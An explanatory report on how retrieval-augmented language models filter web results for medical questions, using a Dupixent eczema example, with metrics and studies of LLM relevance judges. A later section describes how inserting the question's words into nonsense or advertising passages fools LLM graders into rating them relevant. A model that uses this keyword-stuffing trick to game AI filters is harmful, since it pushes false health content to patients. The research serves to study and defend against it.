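# Filtering web search results with language models to answer medical questions: how reliable it is and how unsupported answers arise

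## How does a language model answer a medical question from web search?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. It can answer a medical question from its training alone, but that training ended on some date and the answer comes without references. The common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds texts relevant to the question and the model receives them as input when it writes its answer.

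The texts can come from a fixed medical library, as with OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians that searches only an index of biomedical literature. General chatbots and AI search products mostly rely on open-web search, which covers every website the search engine has indexed, so the same list of results includes pages from drug regulators, hospitals, shops and hobbyists. Masanneck describes the trade-off in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*: web access always gives a model new information, but nonprofessional pages may overwhelm it. The system therefore filters the results before writing an answer. A model scores each result for its relevance to the question, and the software drops those with low scores.

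### Who asks

Google places AI Overviews, short generated summaries with links, above its ordinary search results. In his speech *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive Pichai (2026) said that more than 2.5 billion people a month use AI Overviews and more than one billion use AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search. Those totals cover searches on all subjects. The largest published number for health alone comes from OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health-related questions to the chatbot. This is the company's own count, and it includes questions about exercise routines as well as lab results. It does not separate answers written after a web search from answers written without one.

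Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of those who use chatbots for health, 95% find the information at least somewhat helpful. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 29% of adults reported using AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier, and 44% had little or no confidence that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot. People also see AI answers without asking for them. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search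 results.

Some people act on what they read. Gallup estimated from a survey in late 2025 that about 14 million American adults had skipped a visit to a health care provider after using AI. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) retell the case of a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what he had read or whether ChatGPT had searched the web.

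### From the question to the cited answer

Suppose someone types "Can dupixent treat eczema?" The right answer is yes, with conditions. Dupixent is the brand name of dupilumab, an injected antibody that blocks some of the immune signals that inflame the skin. In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for adults with moderate-to-severe atopic dermatitis, the most common form of eczema, when prescription creams do not control the disease. The agency later extended the approval to children.

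The software first turns the question into search queries. In what Google calls query fan-out, the model writes several related queries and runs them at the same time. Google's guide for website owners gives the example of a person with a lawn full of weeds, for whom the model might also look up the best herbicides and ways to remove weeds without chemicals. For the eczema question, the queries might include "dupilumab atopic dermatitis trial" and "dupixent side effects". This rewriting matters a good deal in medicine because patients and medical writers use different words, and a trial report may contain neither "Dupixent" nor "eczema".

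The search engine then looks up each query in its index, a stored and sorted copy of the web, and returns a ranked list of pages. Google uses the same core ranking systems for this as for its ordinary results, and its AI Overviews can draw only on pages eligible to appear in those results.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. One model that Masanneck tested had a limit of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and another had a limit of 200,000. Because a dozen web pages contain a lot of text, many systems split each page into passages, often of a few hundred words, and handle them separately. If the sentence on eczema lands in one passage and the restriction to moderate and severe cases lands in the next, the filter may keep the first and drop the second. Google advises website owners that they don't need to split up their pages, since its systems can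 find the relevant part of a page that covers several topics.

To filter the passages, a model then scores each one by how well it matches the question, and the software keeps the best few or all those above a set threshold. Google does not say in the guide what its threshold is or how its systems calculate the scores.

The model that writes the answer receives only the question, the passages that the filter kept and an instruction to work from them. Any sentence in the answer may still draw on a passage, on the model's training or on both, and readers can't tell which from the wording.

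The last step is adding citations. Some systems have the model write a source marker after each statement, while others match finished sentences to pages afterwards. In both designs, software chooses the link, which may lead to a page that doesn't address the statement. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), which collected AI Overviews for 3,481 health questions, cites earlier research in which people rarely checked an Overview against its sources. The Overviews it collected averaged 283 words, and those with links had eight or nine, so checking every source would take a lot of reading.

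### Four pages about one drug

Suppose the search for the eczema question returns four pages. One is the official drug information. Another, on a wellness site with no named author, contains the false claim that Dupixent does nothing for eczema. A third advertises a herbal cream with the promise that it will clear eczema in a week. The last is a forum thread about taking injection pens through airport security, which turned up because one traveller mentioned Dupixent.

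A web page can be a "good" or "bad" source in at least three senses. It is relevant if it contains information that bears on the question, whether or not that information is true. It is credible if the page and its publisher deserve trust on the subject. It is correct if its content agrees with the medical evidence.

| Page | Relevant to the question? | Credible? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official drug information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
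| Wellness page with the false claim | Yes | No | No |
| Herbal cream advertisement | No: eczema, but nothing on Dupixent | No | No |
| Forum thread on injection pens | No | No | Yes, about airports |

The wellness page is highly relevant because it answers the exact question in plain words, but its answer is wrong. A page that is relevant to a health question but contradicts the medical evidence is a misleading page. Everything in the forum thread may be true, but none of it helps answer the question. A page from a credible publisher can also be wrong because it is out of date. For example, doctors might have written in a 2015 hospital leaflet that the drug was still in trials, which was correct then but would misinform a patient who relied on it today.

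The advertisement is a borderline case. A lenient judge might call it relevant because it is about treating eczema. Two careful people can disagree about it, which is one reason researchers measure how often judges agree.

Unlike the other three, support is a property of a statement and its citation together. A cited statement is supported if the cited page backs it and unsupported otherwise. If the answer reads "Dupixent does not treat eczema" and links to the wellness page, the statement is supported but false. If it reads "Dupixent is a treatment for moderate-to-severe eczema" and links to the forum thread, the statement is true but unsupported. In a real example from Agnoli and colleagues, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the AI Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. Across their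 whole collection, how well the cited pages backed an Overview was unrelated to its accuracy as measured by physicians' criteria.

Many people would call the head-bump instruction a hallucination, which usually means fluent model output that is false or has no basis in any source. Because the word covers both faults, a count of "hallucinations" is hard to interpret unless the researchers explain which fault they counted.

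### How researchers score a filter

Researchers test a filter by comparing its decisions with a person's. For example, a doctor might read twenty passages and mark each as relevant or not, and the filter would sort the same twenty.

| | Doctor: relevant | Doctor: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter keeps | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Filter drops | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Precision is the share of kept passages that are relevant. If a filter keeps 10 passages and 6 are relevant, its precision is 0.60. Recall is the share of relevant passages that the filter kept. If there were 8 relevant passages and the filter kept 6, its recall is 0.75. A stricter filter usually keeps fewer irrelevant passages but discards more relevant ones. A filter that keeps everything has perfect recall but is useless because it removes no irrelevant passages.

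F1 combines precision and recall in one score, twice their product divided by their sum, which here is 0.9 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.67. Because F1 falls sharply when either part is low, a filter cannot score well by keeping everything or by keeping only one clearly relevant passage. F1 also weighs the two kinds of error equally, which is questionable in medicine, where losing the only passage with a warning about a drug seems a good deal worse than keeping an irrelevant forum thread.

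All three scores measure only how well the filter matches the doctor's marks for relevance, so in the Dupixent example a filter that keeps the official information and the wellness page, and drops the other two, scores a perfect 1.0. The scores also cover only the passages that the search returned, so a page that the search never found does not lower the filter's recall.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. In the table, the doctor and the filter agree on 14 of 20 passages, or 70%. The doctor marks 40% of passages as relevant and the filter keeps 50%. Two judges sorting at random at those rates would agree on "relevant" for 20% of passages and on "not relevant" for 30%, so they would agree half the time. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.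 A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when nearly all the results are irrelevant. If the doctor marks one passage in twenty as relevant and the filter drops all twenty, they agree on 95% of the passages, but kappa is 0.

Published kappa values are higher than in the toy example. In Masanneck's study, two neurologists graded 3,640 chatbot answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong, with a kappa of 0.86. Agnoli and colleagues used software to check whether cited pages supported the statements in AI Overviews. On 100 statements, the software agreed with human coders 81% of the time, for a kappa of 0.61. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the coders found support where the software had found none. The software's errors were therefore mostly missed support, which can't be seen from the agreement rate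 or the kappa.

Human judges are an imperfect standard too. Agnoli and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, with physicians on whether answers met written medical criteria. They measured agreement with a version of F1 averaged over the "met" and "not met" verdicts. The model's agreement with the physicians was 0.707, compared with 0.681 among the physicians themselves. An LLM judge (a language model that grades texts in place of a person) can therefore agree with doctors about as well as they agree with each other, though all of them disagree fairly often.

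### Where the answer goes wrong

The evidence may never reach the model, for example because no query returned the official drug information or because the filter removed it. The model then writes from its training or from whatever results remain, such as the herbal advertisement. It may still write a correct sentence but cite a page that does not support it.

The filter can also keep the wrong page. If it keeps the wellness page, a model that follows its instructions can report that Dupixent does not work, with an accurate citation. DeVerna and colleagues note more generally that being able to draw on many sources at once does not guarantee that a system will put reliable medical evidence first.

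Finally, the search can return the right page and the model can misreport it. For example, the official information for Dupixent covers moderate-to-severe eczema that creams have not controlled, but the answer might say "Dupixent cures eczema". The mistake is harder to spot because the answer links to an excellent page.

These failures can look the same to a reader. Someone who sees "Dupixent does not help with eczema" and a link cannot tell whether the official page was missing, whether it was passed over for the wellness page, or whether the model misstated its contents. Finding out requires the queries, the full list of results and the passages that the filter kept, but a user of a commercial product normally sees only the answer and its links.

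## How does the software decide which pages to keep?

Software filters search results by giving each one a score. The fastest method uses a model to turn the question and the page into two lists of numbers, then compares the lists. A reranker is slower because it reads the question and the page together. Developers can also ask a general language model to grade each page on a written scale, or train a small model to predict whether a page will help the larger model that writes the answer. Many systems combine these methods, using the fastest to search millions of pages and slower ones to sort the few dozen it finds.

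### Comparing embeddings

Older search engines mostly match words. BM25, the standard keyword formula, scores a page higher if it contains more of the question's words, especially rare ones. It finds a trial report that never mentions "Dupixent" only if one of the rewritten queries contains words that appear in the report.

An embedding model can match texts that share no words. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers, which mathematicians call a vector. No single number means anything to a person, but texts about similar things get similar lists. The software then calculates the cosine similarity of two vectors:

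cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector, d is the page's, and |q| and |d| are their lengths (the square root of the sum of the squares of each vector's numbers). The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The table shows this with three-number vectors for the question "Can dupixent treat eczema?" The numbers are invented for illustration. Each vector has a length of 1, so the similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

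| Text | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | |
| Official drug information | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| Wellness page with the false claim | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.768 + 0.168 + 0 = 0.936 |
| Forum thread on injection pens | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | 0.224 + 0 + 0 = 0.224 |

With a cut-off of 0.8, the software drops the forum thread and keeps both the official page and the wellness page, even though they contradict each other. This is how the method is meant to work, because the score mostly measures similarity of subject and both pages are about whether Dupixent treats eczema.

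Adding "not" to a sentence changes its embedding very little. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models rated the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth rated them equally. One model gave the negation a similarity score of 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82. Cao also tested the models on a large collection of English sentence pairs. Among pairs that people had rated as nearly identical in meaning, the models on average still placed the negation closer to the original in almost a quarter of cases. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that embeddings may also rate "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" as very similar.

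van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, ran a harder test on many more models. Each test item has two nearly identical passages that differ by a negation, and two questions, each of which matches one of the passages. A model passes only if it ranks the right passage first for both questions, so guessing passes 25% of the time. Most embedding models did worse than that. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large passed 22.6% of the items, and several others passed fewer than 10%. A model can fall below chance by ignoring the negation, because it then puts the same passage first for both questions and always fails. One embedding model, GritLM-7B, reached 39%, so the weakness varies from model to model.

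### How an embedding model learns what is similar

Embedding models learn from matched pairs of texts. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained MedCPT, a medical embedding model, on pairs from the search logs of PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers. They took three years of anonymous logs and removed searches for author names and journal titles, which left 255 million pairs, each made up of a query and an article the searcher clicked on.

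MedCPT has one encoder for queries and another for articles. During training, the software takes a batch of pairs and, for each query, treats the clicked article as the match and every other article in the batch as a non-match. It then calculates a loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce:

loss = −log [ exp(q·d) ÷ (exp(q·d₁) + exp(q·d₂) + … + exp(q·dₘ)) ]

To get q·d, multiply the matching entries of the query's vector and the clicked article's vector, then add the products. The bottom of the fraction adds up the same quantity for every article in the batch, so the fraction is the clicked article's share of the total. If the three illustrative pages formed a batch and the user had clicked on the official one, its share would be 40.7%, against 39.8% for the wellness page and 19.5% for the forum thread, and the loss would be 0.90. Training changes the encoders slightly to raise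 the first share and lower the other two, then moves on to the next batch. MedCPT also calculates the loss in the other direction, from article to query, and gives more weight to pairs with more clicks.

On a set of searches in the COVID-19 literature, the model that Jin and colleagues started from scored 0.059 out of 1, and the encoders scored 0.697 after this training. The training also explains what the encoders miss. The other articles in a batch are close to a random sample, so the model seldom has to tell apart two articles that disagree about the same drug. A click shows that a searcher found a title interesting, which is weak evidence that the article is right. The encoders can also confuse names that a doctor would not. Jin and colleagues found that a search for the gene MAP3K3 also returned articles that mention only MAP3K7.

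Keyword search is still competitive. Averaged over five biomedical search tests, the keyword method BM25 scored 0.454, while MedCPT's encoders alone scored 0.443. MedCPT scored higher than BM25, at 0.510, only after Jin and colleagues added a reranker.

Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, tried to find both papers that support a medical claim and papers that contradict it. They measured success by mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 if the right paper comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. One version, which combined embedding search with 25 negative rewordings of each claim, scored 0.988 at finding support but 0.023 at finding contradiction. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the failure to embeddings that lose negation, but their other results suggest a more complicated cause. Keyword search with no rule for negation also did poorly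 on contradictions, scoring 0.109. When they kept only sentences containing phrases such as "no evidence of" and then checked them with a second model, the score rose to 0.750 with keyword search and 0.766 with embeddings. Adding these two steps made much more difference than the type of search.

### Reading the question and page together

An embedding model can process millions of pages before anyone asks a question, then encode only the question when it arrives. It therefore has to compress each page without using the question. A reranker takes the question and the passage as a single input, so it can compare them word by word. Because it has to run again for every pair, developers usually apply it only to the top results of a search that needs less computation.

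One widely used reranker is monoT5, which Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020) introduced in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*. The software fills in a template with the query, the document and the word "Relevant:", and the model predicts the next word. Nogueira and colleagues trained it on about 500,000 pairs of a Bing search query and a relevant passage, together with irrelevant passages, so that it would output "true" for relevant passages and "false" for the rest. The score is the probability of "true" when those are the only two options:

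score = exp(t) ÷ (exp(t) + exp(f))

Here t and f are the raw numbers that the model assigns to "true" and "false". For example, if t is 2.0 and f is 0.5, the score is about 0.82.

The word "true" only labels a passage as relevant, whether or not the passage is correct. Nogueira and colleagues retrained the model to output "hot" for relevant passages and "cold" for irrelevant ones, and with the full training data it ranked passages almost as well (a mean reciprocal rank of 0.353, against 0.355 with the original words). A well-written wellness page that answers the question directly could therefore get a high probability of "true" even if its answer is false.

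Because monoT5 can read only about 512 tokens at once, Nogueira and colleagues split long documents into overlapping ten-sentence passages and gave each document the score of its best passage. This makes sense for finding an answer buried in a long article, but it also means that a page with one highly relevant paragraph scores as well as a page that is useful throughout.

Rerankers handle negation better than embeddings do. In the test by van den Elsen and colleagues, the largest monoT5 model passed 50.6% of the items and a newer reranker from Jina passed 65.2%. Language models that sort a list of passages did better still, with OpenAI's o3-mini passing 77.3%. These were the models of early 2025, and people get all of the items right. Better handling of negation would not settle the Dupixent case, though. In the test, the question determines which of two passages is right, but both the official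 page and the wellness page answer "Can dupixent treat eczema?", so a reranker that interpreted both correctly could still score both highly.

Finding better passages also improves answers less than one might expect. In *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes*, Ali, Strachan and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 questions about the records of 200 surgery patients and used MedCPT's reranker to sort up to 60 passages for each question. Reranking put the right passage in the top ten for 60.6% of questions, up from 46.6%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 44.8% to 48.6%. For 222 questions, the first search had not found the right passage, so the reranker could not score it. For another 222, the right passage was in the top ten but the answer was still wrong. The correctness figures are rough because models from the same family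 wrote and graded the answers. Some notes also repeat the same facts, so a passage that did not count as the right one may still have contained the answer.

The results look better when the collection is small and clean. Zhang, Phan and colleagues, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, tested 109 questions against the pages of a single educational website on heart failure. MedCPT's reranker placed 93% of the relevant documents in the top seven. An open-web search covers far more pages, many from publishers that sell products or services.

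### Asking a language model for a grade

A general language model can grade pages without any special training. The developer writes a scale, inserts the question and one passage, and asks for a number. A simple prompt might be:

> Question: {question}
> Passage: {passage}
> How useful is this passage for answering the question?
> 0 = It is about something else.
> 1 = It is about the same subject but does not answer the question.
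> 2 = It answers part of the question.
> 3 = It answers the question directly and fully.
> Reply with one number.

A careful grader following these instructions would probably give the official Dupixent information a 3, the forum thread a 0 and the herbal cream advertisement a 1. It could also give the wellness page a 3, because "Dupixent does nothing for eczema" is a direct and full answer. The prompt doesn't include an instruction to check whether the answer is correct. If the developer added that instruction, the grader would have to rely on its own medical knowledge, and the score would no longer measure relevance alone.

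Researchers' prompts differ in small ways that matter. In *UMBRELA*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) published an open version of the method that Microsoft's researchers developed to label search results for Bing. It also uses a scale from 0 to 3, and its prompt includes an instruction to consider the intent of the search, how well the passage matches that intent and how trustworthy the passage is, and then to give one final score. A score of 2 therefore doesn't show whether the passage was off the subject or came from a doubtful source.

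A loose definition of the top grade can let the wrong pages in. *Adaptive Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) describes a system built for a biomedical question-answering contest. The system sorts documents with two rerankers, then has a language model grade them from 0 to 2. The top grade is for documents with information that answers the question, "including mention of key terms or entities". On a literal reading, the forum thread could get a 2 because one traveller mentioned Dupixent.

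Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, used a more careful scale from 0 to 4, with a separate grade for passages that contradict a condition in the question. They took the same kind of test items as van den Elsen and colleagues, placed the passages among other search results and had Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B grade the top 20. It ranked the right passage above its near-identical opposite for 77% of 2,736 questions. A mix of embedding and keyword scores did so for 52%, and a conventional reranker for 70%.

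Ties led to 61% of the remaining errors. The model gave both passages the same grade for 27% of the questions, usually the top grade, so the software had to order them by the older scores. With only five possible grades, two passages can easily share one even when they give opposite answers.

On this scale, the grade for contradiction depends on whether a page contradicts the question. Suppose a patient has already read the wellness page and asks, "Why doesn't Dupixent work for eczema?" The wellness page agrees with the premise of that question, and the official page contradicts it. A grader that follows the scale strictly could keep the false page and drop the true one.

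### Predicting whether a passage will help

The methods described so far check the passage against the question. A developer can instead train a small filter to predict whether the passage improves the final answer. The filter can learn from medical experts' labels or from the answering model's behaviour.

Sohn, Park and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Rationale-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering*, with a system called RAG2. They used multiple-choice questions from medical exams, which have known answers. For each question, the answering model wrote out its reasoning and chose an option, once on its own and once with a retrieved passage. If the model was wrong on its own and right with the passage, the passage had clearly helped. That rule isn't very informative when the model is right both times or wrong both times.

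Sohn and colleagues therefore added a measure of how confident the model was, based on perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes, given the words before it. The perplexity of a text with L words (strictly, L tokens) is

PPL = exp [ −(1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) ]

where p₁ is the probability of the first word, p₂ that of the second, and so on. If the model gave every word in its reasoning a probability of 0.25, the perplexity would be 4. If the passage raised each probability to 0.5, the perplexity would fall to 2. The benefit of the passage is the difference:

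ΔPPL = PPL without the passage − PPL with the passage

In this example it is 2. Because a small drop may mean nothing, Sohn and colleagues set a threshold that only the largest 25% of the differences passed. They combined this test with the check on right and wrong answers to label passages as helpful or not helpful, and discarded some cases instead of labeling them. They then trained Flan-T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters (adjustable numbers), to predict the label from the question and the passage. The comparison takes a lot of computation, but it is done only in training. When someone asks a new question, the trained model reads each passage once and decides whether to keep it.

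In one example, a man had severe breathing trouble from chronic lung disease, and the best next step was a mask that delivers air under pressure. The answering model first chose to put a tube into his windpipe. When it received a passage about a collapsed lung, it switched to inserting a needle into his chest. The passage was medically accurate, but the patient did not have a collapsed lung. After the filter removed it, the model received a passage on treating lung disease and chose the mask.

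The effect was smaller over the whole set of exam questions. Llama-3-8B, the open model that Sohn and colleagues tested most closely, got 57.7% of questions in the style of the US licensing exam right without any search. Adding the top passage from MedCPT without filtering lowered this to 55.3%. The filter raised it to 58.6%, about the same as when GPT-4o decided which passages to keep (58.5%). The complete system reached 64.6%, but it also used better search queries and drew equally on four medical collections, so the filter accounts for only part of the gain. With GPT-4o as the answering model, the complete system raised the average over three exams only from 86.0% to 86.9%, because stronger models already answer more questions correctly without search and have less room to improve.

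The filter's labels also depend on the model that produced them. A passage that helps a weak model may be useless to a strong one, so a developer who changes the answering model may need to train the filter again. Sohn and colleagues labelled passages one at a time, which misses cases where two passages help only in combination. Their passages came from research papers, textbooks and clinical guidelines, so the filter had little training on wellness sites or advertisements, where a false page may make the answering model more confident.

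### Choosing the cut-off

Each of these methods produces a score, and someone still has to decide how high a score is high enough. In the Dupixent example, moving the cut-off has the following effect, with the official page and the wellness page both counted as relevant:

| Cut-off | Pages kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Official | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | Official, wellness | 1.00 | 1.00 |
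| 0.20 | Official, wellness, forum | 0.67 | 1.00 |

By the usual measures, 0.80 is the best cut-off, but only 0.95 protects the patient from the false claim. The higher cut-off works only because the official page has the highest score in this illustrative example. If the official page and the wellness page swapped scores, that cut-off would keep only the wellness page.

A stricter cut-off can also remove information the patient needs. A passage on who should not take Dupixent has less in common with the question than a page that repeats "Dupixent" and "eczema" in every line, so it may be the first useful passage removed. A looser cut-off keeps the warning but also keeps irrelevant text that may distract the answering model, as in the lung disease case.

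A cut-off also doesn't carry over from one model to another. Cao found that most of the embedding models gave unrelated sentences scores between 0.2 and 0.8, but one family of models, E5, gave them scores between 0.6 and 1. With E5, a cut-off of 0.8 could let through many unrelated pages. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) turned rerankers' scores into yes-or-no decisions by picking the best cut-off on one set of test questions and applying it to another. The method worked best for rerankers whose scores cluster near the two ends of the scale, since few passages then fall close to the cut-off. Rank1, which writes out its reasoning before deciding, was much less sensitive to the exact cut-off than monoT5 and the other reranker they tested.

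Developers don't always choose a cut-off with the task in mind. Bian and colleagues took theirs from a production system, which dropped embedding scores below 0.30 and scores from a second, word-based model below 0.20. Its developers had set those values on an unrelated collection of Chinese texts, and Bian and colleagues used them unchanged in an English test.

Some systems keep a fixed number of results instead of applying a score cut-off. Ali and colleagues, for example, kept the top ten. This guarantees that the answering model has something to read, but it fills the list with poor pages when there are no good ones. A score cut-off can leave the list empty, and the model then has only its training to rely on.

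A system can also apply a separate cut-off for trust. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking news articles that sorts up to 1,000 results with monoT5 and has a language model judge their relevance. It then keeps the top three relevant results from websites that score at least 0.7 on a published list of trust ratings. Websites missing from the list score 0, so a small hospital that nobody had rated would count as untrustworthy. But because relevance and trust are scored separately, it is possible to see why a page was dropped.

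### What companies disclose

Very little is public about how commercial AI search products filter health pages. Google has a general guide for website owners, and the UMBRELA prompt reproduces a method from Bing. However, Upadhyay and colleagues present the prompt as a way to label results for training and testing search engines, so it doesn't show how Microsoft filters pages before one of its chatbots writes an answer.

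A commercial filter might work like the published research systems, with a fast search, a reranker and perhaps a language model that makes the final decision. But the research can't show which of these a given product uses, where its cut-offs are or whether it treats health questions differently. Companies can change any of this without telling users.

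## Do language models and people agree on which pages are relevant?

When the only choices are relevant and irrelevant, the better language models agree with trained assessors about as often as people agree with each other. But most models label more passages relevant than people do, especially passages that repeat the question's words, so a filter built on one tends to keep text that a person would drop.

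Most of the evidence comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Teams run their search systems on the same questions, and NIST's assessors grade the passages the systems return, usually from 0 (nothing to do with the question) to 3 (dedicated to the question and containing an answer). Researchers can then have a language model grade the same passages and compare the two sets of labels. The questions cover all subjects, not only health, and the assessors don't check whether a passage is true or comes from a trustworthy publisher.

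### How often the labels match

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) had nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI grade 4,222 passages that NIST had already graded for 129 questions from TREC 2021 and 2022. Each model graded every passage with three prompts, and grades of 2 and 3 counted as relevant. Most of the larger models had kappa values with the NIST grades within the range that earlier studies had found between pairs of people. GPT-4o did about as well as the best human pairs. The comparison is rough because the human figures came from other collections of questions.

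Those agreement scores hide large differences in how the models make mistakes. The table gives the results for the shortest prompt.

| Labeller | Passages called relevant | "Relevant" labels that NIST confirmed | "Not relevant" labels that NIST confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST assessors | 33% | | |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 56% | 92% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 49% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 49% | 94% |
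| Command R+ | 84% | 39% | 98% |

These models are usually right when they reject a passage but often wrong when they accept one, and Command R+ was wrong about more than half of the passages it accepted. GPT-4o was as strict as the assessors, but this lowered its recall. Judging by the figures, it missed about a third of the passages they had marked as relevant.

Other researchers have found similar agreement. Meng and colleagues compared UMBRELA, the open version of Bing's grading method, with NIST's labels from five years of TREC. With GPT-4o as its model, UMBRELA reached a kappa between 0.42 and 0.50 on yes-or-no labels. The reranker Rank1 did almost as well, and monoT5 mostly did worse.

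Agreement drops when the model has to choose among several grades of relevance. It also depends on how much information the model has about what the searcher wants. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) reports that open models can match people's labels better when the prompt includes a structured description of the information need as well as the search query. A filter given only a four-word query has much less of this information.

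### Passages that repeat the question

Alaofi and colleagues noticed that the passages models wrongly accepted often contained words from the question. On average, passages that GPT-4 wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the question's words, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected.

To test whether the question's words alone caused the error, the researchers built nonsense passages of 100 random words from a collection of American English. They then inserted the question, either whole at a random position or with its words scattered. These passages contain no information, so all of them should get a 0. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 graded about 26% of them as perfectly relevant. It made fewer such errors with the longer prompts, one of which asked for an explanation before the grade.

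They repeated the test with real passages that both NIST and the model had graded 0. Adding the question to these passages misled the models more often, though GPT-4 usually raised the grade only to 1. GPT-4o was the least affected, particularly on the nonsense passages. Inserting a claim that the passage contained the exact answer also did not mislead most of the larger models.

Website owners have long filled pages with likely search terms, a practice called keyword stuffing, to rank higher in search results. The seller of the herbal cream could put "Can dupixent treat eczema?" in a heading above the advertisement. The page would still contain no information about Dupixent, but a model prone to this error might grade it as an answer.

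Good agreement with people is only a partial safeguard. Models with a higher kappa tended to make fewer errors on the stuffed passages (a correlation of −0.68), but models given the shortest prompt agreed well with people and were still much easier to fool. Alaofi and colleagues acknowledge that matching words also influence people, but they did not test people on the nonsense passages.

### Grades that run too high

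The models in that experiment date from 2023 and 2024. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the same bias in four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba. On the four-grade scale, the models gave 45% to 67% of passages a higher grade than the assessor had, and 5% to 12% a lower one. On yes-or-no labels, they were more generous than the assessor with 19% to 45% of passages and stricter with 2% to 11%. Kappa was 0.16 to 0.42 for yes-or-no labels and 0.09 to 0.24 for grades.

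The models rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade. More often they graded it "related" or "highly relevant", so a filter that accepts everything graded above 0 would keep it.

Discarding labels that the model assigned with low probability would not catch the errors here. In the 2019 questions, Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B gave an average probability of 0.977 to its correct "relevant" labels and 0.976 to its wrong ones.

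Yu and colleagues also had the models pick the better of two passages, then swapped the order and asked again. In 24% to 45% of pairs, the choice changed with the order. When it didn't change, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. The models often failed to tell the two passages apart, but they seldom chose the worse one in both orders.

In the last experiment, Yu and colleagues separated meaning from wording by adding one sentence to the start of passages that both the assessors and the model had graded irrelevant. For the question "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence stated that the fish keep getting bigger throughout their lives, without using either "goldfish" or "grow". Another version was just the question. Most models gave the passages with the answer added a 1 or 2, and rarely a 3. With only the question added, Google's Gemma gave most passages a 3, while Mistral and Qwen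 were much less likely to do so.

This weakness is especially likely to affect trial reports, since they may contain none of the words that patients use. A model like Gemma could grade a sound report on dupilumab below an advertisement that repeats the question. Gemma is a small model, and GPT-4o's resistance suggests that stronger models make this mistake less often. But a filter has to read many passages for every question, so developers have a reason to choose small, cheap models.

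### Why researchers use the labels anyway

Language models are far cheaper than human assessors. Grading all 4,222 passages with the shortest prompt cost Alaofi and colleagues $2.63 with Llama 3 70B and $29.49 with GPT-4. Microsoft has used language models, together with expert human labellers, for most of Bing's offline measurements since late 2022.

The labels also work well for ranking whole search systems from best to worst. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, using 77 sets of results that 19 teams submitted to TREC 2024. UMBRELA graded passages for all 301 questions, and NIST's assessors graded passages for 27 of them entirely by hand. The researchers compared the two methods on those 27 questions by scoring each system once with each set of labels. They used nDCG@20, a measure from 0 to 1 that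 is higher when a system puts highly graded passages near the top of its first 20 results.

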